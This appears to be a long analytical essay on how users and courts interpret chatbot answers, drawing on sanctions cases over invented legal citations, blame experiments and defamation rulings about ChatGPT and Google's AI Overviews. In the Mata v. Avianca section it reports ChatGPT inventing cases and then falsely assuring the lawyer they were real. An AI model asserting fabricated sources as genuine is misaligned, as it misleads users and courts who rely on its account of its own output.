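People seldom have to answer to anyone for believing a companion chatbot, but lawyers who copy a chatbot's citations into a court filing do, because the other side will probably try to look the cases up. If a case doesn't exist, the judge may demand an explanation, sometimes under oath. These explanations provide the user's own account of what they thought they were reading, which browsing records and conversation logs lack. Because they come from a small and unusual group, though, they can show that a belief occurs but not how common it is.

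The lawyer has made a claim to the court. Under Rule 11 of the US federal rules of civil procedure, anyone who files a paper certifies that, as far as they know after a reasonable inquiry, existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports their case. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) explains that lawyers get into trouble over AI because they are responsible for the accuracy of their filings, however they produced them. How the lawyer took the chatbot's answer before filing it remains an open question.

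### Steven Schwartz's "super search engine"

In the best-documented case, *Mata v. Avianca*, the federal judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023 on the lawyer Steven Schwartz, a colleague and their firm for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Schwartz's client, Roberto Mata, had sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart hit his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, and Schwartz wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

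Schwartz normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had never used ChatGPT, but he had heard about it from the press and his family. He testified that he had "falsely assumed" it was "like a super search engine".

Schwartz's first prompt told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant", where "tolled" means paused. The answer eventually concluded that it is, but cited no cases. Schwartz then typed requests such as "provide case law in support" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT produced summaries and excerpts of decisions that do not exist. In one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, the plaintiff is first Susan Varghese, who sues over a man's death, and then Anish Varghese, whom the airline had kept off an overbooked flight. Judge Castel called the legal analysis in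 *Varghese* "gibberish".

Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases, and the court ordered Mata's side to produce them. Schwartz prepared an affidavit with excerpts from ChatGPT attached. He admitted at the hearing that he had searched for the full *Varghese* decision and failed to find it, but his testimony left it unclear whether he searched before the first filing or only before the affidavit.

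He also asked ChatGPT itself, "Is Varghese a real case" and "Are the other cases you provided fake". ChatGPT replied that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and that the others were real too, and told him to look in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis.

### Two accounts of the same question

A search engine finds documents that other people wrote. If Schwartz took ChatGPT for one, he took its answer as a pointer to a ruling and was trusting only the judges who had supposedly written it. This is closest to the text-to-check reading, since he was relying on a device, but he didn't think its output needed checking. He testified that when he read Avianca's brief, he thought "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere" and that the decision might be unpublished or hard to get.

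His questions to ChatGPT fit the search-engine account less well, because people don't usually ask a search engine whether its results are real. In his first affidavit, on May 25, he wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content". That sounds like testimonial trust, as if he treated ChatGPT as a speaker who had vouched for the cases.

On June 6 he gave a different account of the exchange, saying that he had already suspected *Varghese* was fake when he asked, and that the reply confirmed ChatGPT was answering "without regard for the truth". If so, he was testing a product, as the text-to-check reading would predict. The screenshots he submitted did not show the date of the questions. Castel found his explanations "shifting and contradictory" and treated them as evidence of bad faith.

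So even a user's sworn account of one exchange can support two readings. A third possibility is that by the time of the affidavit, Schwartz was no longer relying on anyone's word that the cases were real. Castel concluded that he knew it was highly probable that *Varghese* did not exist and deliberately avoided finding out. A lawyer who stands by a case he suspects is fake is taking a risk with the court, and his conduct is weak evidence of how he interprets what chatbots tell him.

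Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed the filing, checked it for style and grammar but read none of the cases. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and believed his work would be reliable. When he later saw that some of the decisions were incomplete, he assumed they were the best Schwartz could find in the database he had. LoDuca was relying on Schwartz and, by his own account, had no chatbot answer to interpret.

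### Counts of caught filings

The French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions from around the world. He includes a case if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on content made up by generative AI, and discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference. He also includes some decisions in which one side alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it.

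The database listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Vaquill counted 885 US cases involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving a lawyer. The US cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026.

In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the British barrister Matthew Lee (2026) reports a similar pattern in a separate collection, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. He provisionally classifies 64% of the entries as involving people without a lawyer, 18% as involving lawyers or their firms, and the rest as mixed or unclear. He warns that these figures do not show which group makes more errors.

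To calculate an error rate, researchers would need to know how many filings people prepared with AI and what share of the bad ones courts caught. The three quantities are related as follows:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × share of those that courts catch and record

The 361 cases in the database aren't enough to calculate what share of US lawyers' AI-assisted filings in 2026 contained invented material. That share also depends on how many such filings lawyers made and what fraction of the bad ones courts caught. If lawyers made a million AI-assisted filings and courts caught half of the bad ones, there would be 722 bad filings, or 0.07% of the total. If lawyers made only 100,000 and courts caught a tenth of the bad ones, there would be 3,610, or 3.6%.

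The growth in cases is equally hard to interpret. Recorded cases rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 in 2026 up to October. But if lawyers made twice as many AI-assisted filings in the second period, and courts caught the same share of the bad ones, the error rate would have fallen by about 13%.

Fortune (2025) described the cases as outliers when there were at least 139. They may well be, but as Vaquill points out, nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. Charlotin suspects there are "many, many, many more" cases than he has found (MPR News, 2025).

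Even an accurate error rate would not show how lawyers usually treat a chatbot's answers, because a lawyer who looks up an invented case and deletes it never appears in the database. Most of the people who do appear did not check, or did not check well enough, so using them as evidence that professionals tend to believe chatbots without checking would be circular.

### Explanations from later cases

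The filers' explanations are more useful than the counts for understanding what they thought they were reading. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collected these explanations from US court records. Some lawyers, like Schwartz, compared the tool to a search engine. One in Washington, DC, had used the AI product in the legal database Lexis as a "natural language search engine" and said he had never had a problem with it. This fits the text-to-check reading quite well, since he relied on the tool's good record. But he may also have trusted Lexis as a legal publisher, which would be closer to the company version of the claim reading. He admitted ignoring a warning from Lexis to check the citations.

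Other lawyers said they did not know that chatbots invent cases. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which nearly all the quotations were fabricated. He told the court he had not checked them because he did not know that generative AI often makes up legal sources. This would explain why he believed the quotations, but it does not show whether he trusted the chatbot as he would a person making a claim or as he would a device.

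Ignorance of AI's risks has become a less convincing excuse with time. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persists despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the Louisiana federal judge Jerry Edwards Jr. wrote in May 2026 that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse". The lawyer in that case had used Claude to write a brief, and a law clerk found made-up quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Edwards found seven more quotations that were either missing from the rulings cited or misrepresented them, and fined the lawyer $1,000.

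That lawyer knew Claude had made mistakes, but he still believed its corrected draft was accurate. He may have treated Claude like a junior colleague who can be relied on to fix an error once told about it, which would be the claim reading. Or he may have thought that asking for a correction was like running a spellchecker again. Either way, he seems to have thought the errors were specific to one draft rather than a result of how the system works.

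Lack of time is another common explanation. An Indiana lawyer mainly blamed a three-day deadline, which had led him to have a paralegal draft the brief and left him too little time to review it. This fits the text-to-check reading, but like any explanation based on the time or effort of checking, it also fits a user who takes the answer as a claim but doubts the chatbot. Many filers give more than one reason. A South Carolina lawyer who used Microsoft's Copilot cited both haste and "a naïve understanding of the technology".

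### Trusting somebody else's check

404 Media found that the lawyers most often blamed their assistants. A Florida lawyer had hired a freelance paralegal to help with an appeal and did not look up the cases in the draft. A lawyer in Arizona said the office had trusted an experienced brief writer because of "her professionalism and prior performance". Both explanations describe trust in a colleague. The assistants read the chatbot's answers, and the courts' accounts rarely include what the assistants thought.

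A lawyer can also get invented citations from a client. In a £90 million claim involving Qatar National Bank, a solicitor cited 18 cases that did not exist. His client, Hamad Al-Haroun, apologized and took the blame, saying he had used publicly available AI tools. The Independent's *UK judge warns of risk to justice* reports that the High Court judge Victoria Sharp found it "extraordinary" that a lawyer had relied on his client for the accuracy of legal research. The solicitor presumably took the cases as his client's claims, so his conduct doesn't show how he would have treated them if they had come directly from a chatbot.

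Institutions tend to describe what their staff should have done. After Britain's Crown Prosecution Service cited two nonexistent cases in an extradition dispute, it accepted that the references had probably come from AI but identified the "operative cause" as a human failure to verify them, according to Rowe in *CPS caught citing 'non-existent' cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says*. That explanation treats AI output as text that lawyers must check, but it doesn't describe how this lawyer had taken the answer.

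In some cases the reader may not have noticed that AI was involved. UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court* relays a report in The Guardian about another prosecutor, Ravinder Dhillon, who cited an invented case that probably came from an AI summary in an internet search. She said she had meant to cite a real ruling from 15 years earlier, but the judges called this explanation unsatisfactory. If the summary was the source, she might have read it as an ordinary search result and so never considered whether an AI was making a sincere claim.

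The table sorts the explanations by the reading that each comes closest to.

| Explanation | Closest reading | Why it does not fit neatly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thought the tool was a search engine | Text to check, with reliance on the tool | The filer saw no need to check, and took the cases to be real courts' decisions |
| Did not know that chatbots invent cases | Claim or text to check | People can overestimate a speaker or a device |
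| Asked the chatbot to confirm or correct its own answer | Claim | A user might do the same to test or rerun a tool |
| Ran out of time | Text to check, left unchecked | A filer who doubts a speaker can also run out of time |
| Assumed that somebody else had checked | None | The filer trusted a person, and may not have known about the chatbot |

None of these lawyers told a judge that they had been playing along with make-believe. That is weak evidence against the pretense reading, because on Mallory's account, users can pretend without noticing, and a lawyer who had noticed would be unwise to mention it. The closest explanation came from a lawyer in a case against Apple, who had asked ChatGPT to write a petition calling for the company's chief executive, Tim Cook, to resign. He called the petition a "legal experiment" and stressed that no human had written it. But he presented it as machine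 output worth discussing and had made a few corrections, so he too seems closer to the text-to-check reading.

### The Tromsø school report

Professionals outside the law have made the same mistake. In early 2025, the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø presented a report that proposed closing schools and kindergartens. The report cited many sources that did not exist, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1009*. The local newspaper iTromsø broke the story while using AI to study how the closures would affect families. In *Skolen min*, an account of that investigation, Giske, Skog and colleagues (2026) attribute the false references and some incorrect content to ChatGPT.

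The municipality's chief executive, Stig Tore Johnsen, admitted that staff had used AI as an aid in preparing the evidence for the proposal. Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø* reports that the director responsible for education left her post and the municipality halted its consultation on the closures. "An aid" could mean a search tool, a writing assistant or an adviser, so we can't tell from Johnsen's admission what the staff thought ChatGPT was doing.

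The consulting firm PwC later evaluated the case and found no grounds for thinking that the invented sources had influenced the proposal's conclusion. The municipal council had already decided in principle in 2021 to have fewer and larger schools. If the conclusion came first, the staff may have wanted references mainly because reports of this kind have them. Gershon suggests that ChatGPT users are often filling in a familiar form, and someone doing that may never ask whether the references are true. They may therefore neither take the references as claims nor plan to check them, though the evidence that users treat a chatbot's text this way is thin.

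The same could be true of a legal brief. Schwartz already knew what he had to argue and asked ChatGPT for cases to support it. But he had more reason than the Tromsø staff to care whether the cases were real, because Avianca's lawyers were certain to look them up.

### What filers gain from their explanations

Lawyers facing punishment have a reason to distort the truth. Schwartz first swore that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, then admitted at the hearing that he had found nothing anywhere else. He also claimed he thought "F.3d", the abbreviation for a series of federal court reports, meant "federal district, third department". Castel did not believe that a lawyer with about 30 years in litigation would think this.

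Schwartz had a legal reason to testify that he could not imagine ChatGPT inventing cases. Because the court itself had raised the question of sanctions, Judge Castel could impose them only if the lawyers had acted in subjective bad faith. Deliberately avoiding the truth counts as bad faith, unless the person really believed that nothing was wrong. Schwartz's testimony was therefore both evidence of how he understood ChatGPT's answers and his defense. It may still be true of his first searches, but Castel rejected it for the period after Avianca's lawyers and the court had failed to find the cases.

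Sarah Forey, a barrister in a London housing case, cited five nonexistent cases for a homeless client. She denied using AI and said the cases came from a collection of photocopies. Simpson (2025), in *Judge fury after 'fake' cases cited by rookie barrister in High Court*, quotes the judge's reply that nobody can photocopy a case that does not exist. The judge could not determine whether Forey had used AI, so it is unclear whether her case is relevant here.

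Judges have also given lawyers more reason to confess quickly and less reason to plead ignorance. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, decided in February 2026, a US appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been "more forthcoming". Vaquill cites several similar rulings. If fewer lawyers say in future that they mistook a chatbot for a search engine, the reason may be that they understand chatbots better, or only that they have learned which explanations judges prefer.

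The prompts filers typed before anyone complained are better evidence than what they said afterwards. Schwartz submitted his prompts to the court, and they only partly fit his testimony. He might well have typed "Show me more cases" into a search engine. But he began by telling ChatGPT to "argue", which is a more natural instruction for a junior lawyer than for a search engine.

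## Whom people and courts hold responsible for a false answer

The judges who fined lawyers over invented citations held the user responsible, not ChatGPT or OpenAI, as we would expect if a chatbot's answers were text that the user has to check. Whom people blame for a false answer might therefore show whether they take it as a claim, and whose claim they think it is. Suppose the woman with the two medicines falls ill. Her son blames the chatbot, as though it had made a claim. Her husband blames the company, as though it had made the claim through the chatbot. Her sister blames the woman for not reading the leaflet, as though the answer were text to check.

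All three might mean something else. The sister may think that the chatbot did make a claim but that only a fool would have believed it. The husband may think the company sold a bad product. The son may only mean that the chatbot caused the illness, as people say that black ice was responsible for a crash. People also blame the careless owner of a tool, such as a man who lends his neighbor a rotten ladder that collapses, even though nobody made any claim.

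People who assign blame for a false answer may have a false claim or a faulty device in mind, and it helps to know which, as with users' complaints to a chatbot. Most experiments on blame do not record this because they ask only for a number on a scale.

### Blame for a robot, a company and a person

In Kneer's experiment on lying, participants blamed a robot receptionist about as much as a human one. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, added a company to the comparison. In their story, a farming business puts Jarvis in charge of its potato fields, and Jarvis uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or an AI robot that can make its own decisions. The versions also vary in whether Jarvis knows about the pollution. Either a dry season follows and many people fall ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertilizer and nobody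 does.

Each of 513 participants in the United States read one of the 12 versions. They rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether he knew about the pollution or wanted it. Jarvis's knowledge affected blame far more than whether he was a person, a company or a robot. Knowledge explained about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, compared with about 4% for the type of agent. The company received roughly as much blame as the person. The robot received somewhat less blame than the person in three of the four combinations of knowledge and outcome.

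So people are willing to blame something that isn't human, at least when they have just read that it "knows" what it is doing. Stuart and Kneer also tested whether participants meant "knows" literally. Participants rated four statements on one screen: that Jarvis knew, that he "knew" (in quotation marks), that he had information, and that he was aware. They did not prefer the quotation marks or "had information" more for the robot than for the person, as they should have if they had credited the robot with knowledge only figuratively.

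This is some evidence against the idea that people treat artificial agents as fictional characters, which Stuart and Kneer mention as a possible objection. But participants agreed to about the same degree that the company knew, and few of them can have thought that a company has a mind like a person's. Perhaps people can say that something "knew" without claiming much about its mind. Participants had also already read in the story that the robot knew, so agreeing was the easiest way to show that they had read it.

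Unexpectedly, participants blamed the knowing robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. The effect was only just significant (p = 0.047), and the similar difference for the robot that did not know was not significant, so it may not replicate. Their preferred explanation is that when somebody gets hurt, people look for a human who is really responsible. Participants could rate only Jarvis, so the ratings can't show whether they blamed Shill & Co. instead. If the explanation is right, though, people may blame a chatbot least for its most harmful falsehoods, even if they think it made the claim.

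### Warnings by voice and by vibration

Jarvis acted in the world, but a chatbot usually only informs, like the AI assistants studied in *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023). In the main study, 746 participants were given a story about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car approaches with the right of way. The driver's car has an AI assistant, which is either active or inactive and communicates either by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. The driver then either crashes or avoids the crash.

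Participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, on a scale from −100 to 100. In a follow-up study, 194 new participants read a version of the crash story featuring a warning device that did not use AI. The table shows how the average ratings changed when the system was active rather than inactive.

| System and outcome | Driver's responsibility | System's responsibility |
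| --- | --- | --- |
| AI assistant, crash | −28 | +47 |
| AI assistant, no crash | −43 | +137 |
| Device without AI, crash | −17 | −14 |

The changes in the last row were not significant in the main analysis. So participants shifted some responsibility from the driver to an AI assistant, but they did not hold an ordinary device more responsible when it was working. They described both as tools, so someone can call a chatbot a tool and still think it shares responsibility for a mistake.

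Participants held the assistant just as responsible when it vibrated the steering wheel as when it spoke. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats blame as evidence that people took the AI to be making a claim, because a vibrating wheel doesn't claim anything in the way a passenger's warning would. Participants must have had some other reason to hold the AI responsible. Longin and colleagues suggest that people attribute enough intention to such a system to think it had some control over the outcome. The woman's son might likewise feel that anything so clever should have kept her from harm, whether or not it had vouched for the pills.

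Participants still held the driver more responsible for the crash than the active AI assistant, by 68 points. The simpler explanation is that he was driving and had to give way. The reasoning suggested by the sister's complaint would instead mean that participants saw the assistant's warnings as something for him to check. When a person's role already makes them responsible, as a lawyer's does, blaming them shows little about how anyone interprets the machine.

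The stories varied whether the driver crashed but not whether the warning was accurate, so they only partly resemble a case where a chatbot gives a false answer about medicines. Their results may also overstate how much people blame chatbots. According to Longin and colleagues, an experiment on customers' reactions by Pavone, Meyer-Waarden and Munzel (2023) found that people see chatbots as having no intentions and so don't hold them responsible for their recommendations.

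### Responsibility and punishment

Stuart and Kneer suspected that blame moves from the machine to a human, and later experiments support this. In *Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction*, Kneer and Loi (2025) tested 1,276 people across five areas of AI use. On average, participants held human agents more responsible for harm than equally capable AI agents, but they blamed the supervisors of AI agents more than the supervisors of humans. About half of the participants trusted an AI and a human expert equally when the two were equally capable, though this varied considerably between areas.

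Some philosophers fear that AI will create "responsibility gaps", harms for which nobody is properly to blame because a machine made the decision. Kneer and Loi conclude that ordinary people do not see such gaps, since they find somebody to hold responsible. Kneer and Loi do think it is possible to have what the philosopher John Danaher calls a "retribution gap", where people want to punish somebody but have no suitable target. People may consider an AI system partly responsible, but they can't fine or imprison it.

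Because of this difference, researchers learn less about how people take a chatbot's answer by asking about punishment or compensation than by asking about responsibility. If they ask the woman's son who should pay for her treatment, he will probably name the company, even if he thinks the chatbot itself told her something false.

According to HERA, Voinea and colleagues argue that companies can be responsible for harm involving their chatbots because the companies keep meaningful control over them after release. This argument does not depend on whether a chatbot makes claims, since it would apply equally to a company that operates elevators.

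A study of false chatbot answers could separate these possibilities by asking about each complaint separately. Participants would read about the woman's illness and rate how much the chatbot, the company and the woman each deserved blame for telling somebody something false, for providing something that did not work, and for failing to check. Other participants would answer the same questions about a pharmacist and a thermometer. If participants blamed the chatbot for saying something false much more than others blamed the thermometer for giving a false reading, annoyance with a device would not easily explain the difference.

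### Air Canada's chatbot

Courts can't order a chatbot to pay, so they have to choose among the people and companies involved. Their rulings are therefore rarely evidence about whether the chatbot itself makes claims. They can still show how courts interpret a chatbot's answer, because some lawsuits succeed only if the defendant made a statement.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It answered that passengers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the answer linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied for the reduced fare, but Air Canada refused.

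In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages, for negligent misrepresentation. This means roughly that a business gave inaccurate information without taking reasonable care, and that a customer reasonably relied on it and lost money.

Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a static page. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere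 on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to double-check one part of its website against another.

Rivers's ruling comes close to the company version of the claim reading, since he treated the chatbot's answer as the airline's own representation. He also rejected the idea that the customer should have treated the answer as text to check. But he did so by treating the chatbot like any other page on the website, so the ruling does not depend on the answer having come in a conversation. The case was also an easy one for attributing the answer to a company, because the chatbot was answering a question about Air Canada's fares on the airline's own website. Williams and Bayne doubt that any company speaks through a general-purpose chatbot. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the airline told the tribunal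 nothing about how its system worked.

### The reasonable reader in *Walters v. OpenAI*

The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation over an answer from ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. A journalist named Riehl had asked it to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organization whose board he sat on. ChatGPT falsely told Riehl that Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

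Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that under Georgia law, a statement can be defamatory only if readers could reasonably understand it as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff". Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the output that way. OpenAI repeatedly warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and AEI adds that ChatGPT had told Riehl it could not open the link to the lawsuit and had no information about the period in question. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes Cason's conclusion that a user like Riehl would not have taken the output as fact "without attempting to verify it".

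Cason's reasonable reader therefore comes very close to the text-to-check reading. However, her reasoning conflates whether a reader would take the output as stating a fact with whether the reader would believe it. The warnings gave Riehl good reason to doubt what ChatGPT wrote about Walters, but not obviously any reason to think it wasn't an accusation.

OpenAI went further, suggesting that ChatGPT's outputs can never really be statements of fact because they are "probabilistic", according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*. But the Georgia test concerns how a reader would understand the text, not how the system produces it. A reader who doesn't know how ChatGPT works could still take a plain accusation as a statement of fact.

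Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies* interprets it as holding that, given OpenAI's disclaimer, no reasonable reader would take the outputs as assertions of fact. Goldman notes that if disclaimers are enough, this kind of lawsuit is pointless. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, emphasizes how much weight the court gave to this journalist's familiarity with ChatGPT. Tedone's narrower interpretation fits Cason's words better, since she wrote about a reader "in Riehl's position". She also ruled against Walters on two other grounds: he had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he admitted that he had suffered no actual damages.

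The legal effect of a disclaimer can also differ from its effect on readers, because a judge can decide that a reasonable person would heed the warning even if most people don't. In the German experiment on sunscreen, a disclaimer about a chatbot's data did not reliably change how credible participants found its information.

### Google's AI answers in court

Judges have since considered a case in which one of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, falsely connected two Munich publishers with scams. None of the sources it linked to made that connection. *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026), a post on the American legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, relays a report that a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop spreading the claims. The court called them "the defendant's own statements" because the AI had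 reworked the search results in its own words and added a connection they did not contain. Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026) quotes the court's description of the overview as "a self-contained statement".

Google argued in its defense that users could check the linked sources and generally knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court replied that a company does not normally escape liability for a statement just because readers could disprove it by further research. The court could have accepted Google's claims about users and still ruled against it, so the ruling does not establish that users fail to check. In Pew's browsing data, however, users rarely opened a summary's sources. The ruling was a temporary injunction, and Google has challenged it, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling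 Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

An American court might also treat such text as the company's own. US law generally protects websites from liability for what other people publish on them, but the post on the German ruling argues that this protection would not cover an accusation written by a company's own AI.

In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let a defamation suit against Google go ahead. The conservative commentator Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI falsely accused him of sexual assault, shooting a man and other crimes. He only had to allege facts that were conceivable, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026). Google relied on the Walters ruling, but Adams pointed out that the Georgia court had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, which had not happened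 in Delaware. She postponed deciding what effect Google's disclaimers had. Her decision means only that she could not yet rule out that a reasonable reader would believe the AI's answers.

Starbuck also relied on an answer from the AI that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he wanted the court to disbelieve its AI about his life but believe it about its users. Adams accepted the figure for now because it might be true. Starbuck's two positions can be consistent, because a company's computer might count its users accurately and still get a biography wrong. But the ruling doesn't establish that the AI could count its users.

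James Keene's defamation case against Google may eventually address whether an AI Overview counts as a statement of fact. According to World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗*, an AI Overview said that Keene had murdered three women and was serving a life sentence, when he had served 17 months for a marijuana offense. Google argued that AI Overviews should not count as statements of fact. On September 14, 2026, a federal court in Illinois granted two of Google's requests for dismissal, denied two others and let Keene amend his complaint. World Journal does not specify whether the court rejected the argument about statements of fact.

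In all these defamation cases, the plaintiff needs the output to be a statement, so the company has a reason to deny that it is one. Someone who sues over a defective product doesn't need the output to be a statement. Schrager's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* describes a pending San Francisco case brought by a business owner who used ChatGPT. A commentator quoted in it expects the court to ask whether ChatGPT was defective or the owner used it improperly, and whether its warnings were sufficient. If the owner won because the product was defective or its warnings were insufficient, OpenAI would be liable for a false answer without anyone having decided that the answer was a claim.

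### Actual readers in the court records

None of these judges surveyed readers. The reasonable reader is a legal standard, so a ruling on it is evidence of how the court thinks people should take an answer. The records do describe what a few actual readers did.

Riehl's reaction is the best documented. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* distinguishes Cason's ruling on the reasonable reader from her finding that Riehl did not believe the accusation. He testified that he had doubted it at first, and he confirmed within about 90 minutes that it was false. According to the ABA Journal, he never published it. But Riehl was an experienced ChatGPT user who sat on the board of the organization in question, and checking accusations is part of a journalist's job. His reaction is weak evidence of what someone who had never heard of Walters would have thought.

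In Delaware, two people allegedly went to Starbuck and asked whether the answers from Google's AI were true. Adams wrote that this indicated they "did not immediately discount their veracity", and so supported the inference that some readers believed the answers. In Georgia, a reader's efforts to check an answer had helped to show that he didn't believe it. Both inferences are reasonable, because people check things they think might be true but aren't sure of. We can't tell from either case whether the reader was doubting a speaker or testing a machine's output.

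Moffatt, unlike the others, seems to have believed the chatbot. Moffatt phoned Air Canada on the day of the conversation to ask how large the discount would be, but there is no evidence that Moffatt asked about applying after the flight. Moffatt then bought the tickets and applied for the discount within a week, before there was any dispute. Three months later Moffatt emailed Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and an employee conceded that it contained "misleading words". Sending the screenshot looks like holding the airline to its word, as the company version of the claim reading predicts. But only Air Canada could refund the money, so a customer who thought of the chatbot as a badly designed form would also have sent the screenshot to the airline.

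## How expertise, AI literacy, familiarity and task change the reading

Judge Cason ruled on how a reader in Riehl's position would understand the accusation against Walters, and Riehl knew both ChatGPT and the foundation well. A reader without that knowledge might have understood it differently.

How a user interprets a chatbot's answer could depend on how much she knows about the subject, how much she knows about language models, how often she uses them, and what she asks them to do. These factors often go together, but a cardiologist may never have used a chatbot, and a teenager who uses one every day may have no idea how it works. Researchers have mostly studied how these factors relate to trust, effort or willingness to use AI, so we largely have to infer how they affect users' interpretation of answers.

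### Knowledge of the subject

Suppose a pharmacist reads the chatbot's answer that the two medicines are safe together and knows that it is false. She may still think that the chatbot has made a false claim, as she would if a careless colleague had said it. Or she may dismiss the answer as a malfunction, like a thermometer showing 30°C for a patient who is sitting up and chatting. Her expertise stops her from believing the answer, but it doesn't determine whether she takes it as a claim.

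The formula for the best weight to give advice leads to the same conclusion. The best weight was 0.75 for the museum visitor, but for a guard whose estimates have a third of the advice's error variance, it is (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 0.25. He should change his estimate much less than she does, whether the number came from a guide or an electronic counter. Even if experts give a chatbot's answers less weight than laypeople do, both groups may construe the answers in the same way.

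Expertise might indirectly change how people read a chatbot's statements, because experts can notice mistakes that laypeople might overlook. The inconsistencies in *Varghese*, for example, would give a lawyer reason to suspect that nobody who knew the case wrote the summary. But a lawyer has to read closely to notice such mistakes, and some of the lawyers who filed invented citations did not read them closely.

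The best evidence on this factor comes from *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 319 people who use generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described tasks they had used it for and said whether they had thought critically about each one. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do each task and in their own ability to do it without AI. They reported critical thinking for 59% of the 936 tasks.

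Workers were less likely to report critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely to when they had more confidence in themselves. Each extra point of confidence in the AI roughly halved the odds (a coefficient of −0.69), while each extra point of self-confidence raised them by about 30% (0.26). For a worker with a 59% chance of reporting critical thinking on a task, one more point of confidence in the AI would lower that chance to about 42%, and one more point of self-confidence would raise it to about 65%.

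This fits the idea that people who know a subject question more of what a chatbot tells them about it. But self-confident people aren't always experts, and participants were judging their own thinking. They also counted activities that have little to do with truth, such as rewording a prompt or making an email sound more personal. Only 114 of the 319 described comparing the output with other sources or what they already knew. One, a nurse, checked a pamphlet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines, but she might have done the same if a junior colleague had written it.

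People who don't know the subject may want to check an answer but be unable to. In the same survey, 58 participants mentioned difficulties in inspecting answers, such as not knowing enough about the topic. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) studied Reddit users who turned to AI for legal advice and found that they usually acted on it without reporting any verification. Some may have taken the chatbot's word as they would a lawyer's. Others may have thought of the advice as unverified text but had no affordable way to verify it, and some may have checked it without saying so in their posts.

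### Knowledge of how language models work

AI literacy should affect the reading more directly than subject expertise does, because it concerns the source of the answer. A user who learns that a language model builds its replies by predicting likely words will realize that it can write "I have checked the leaflet" without having checked anything. She then has more reason to check its answers instead of taking them as sincere claims.

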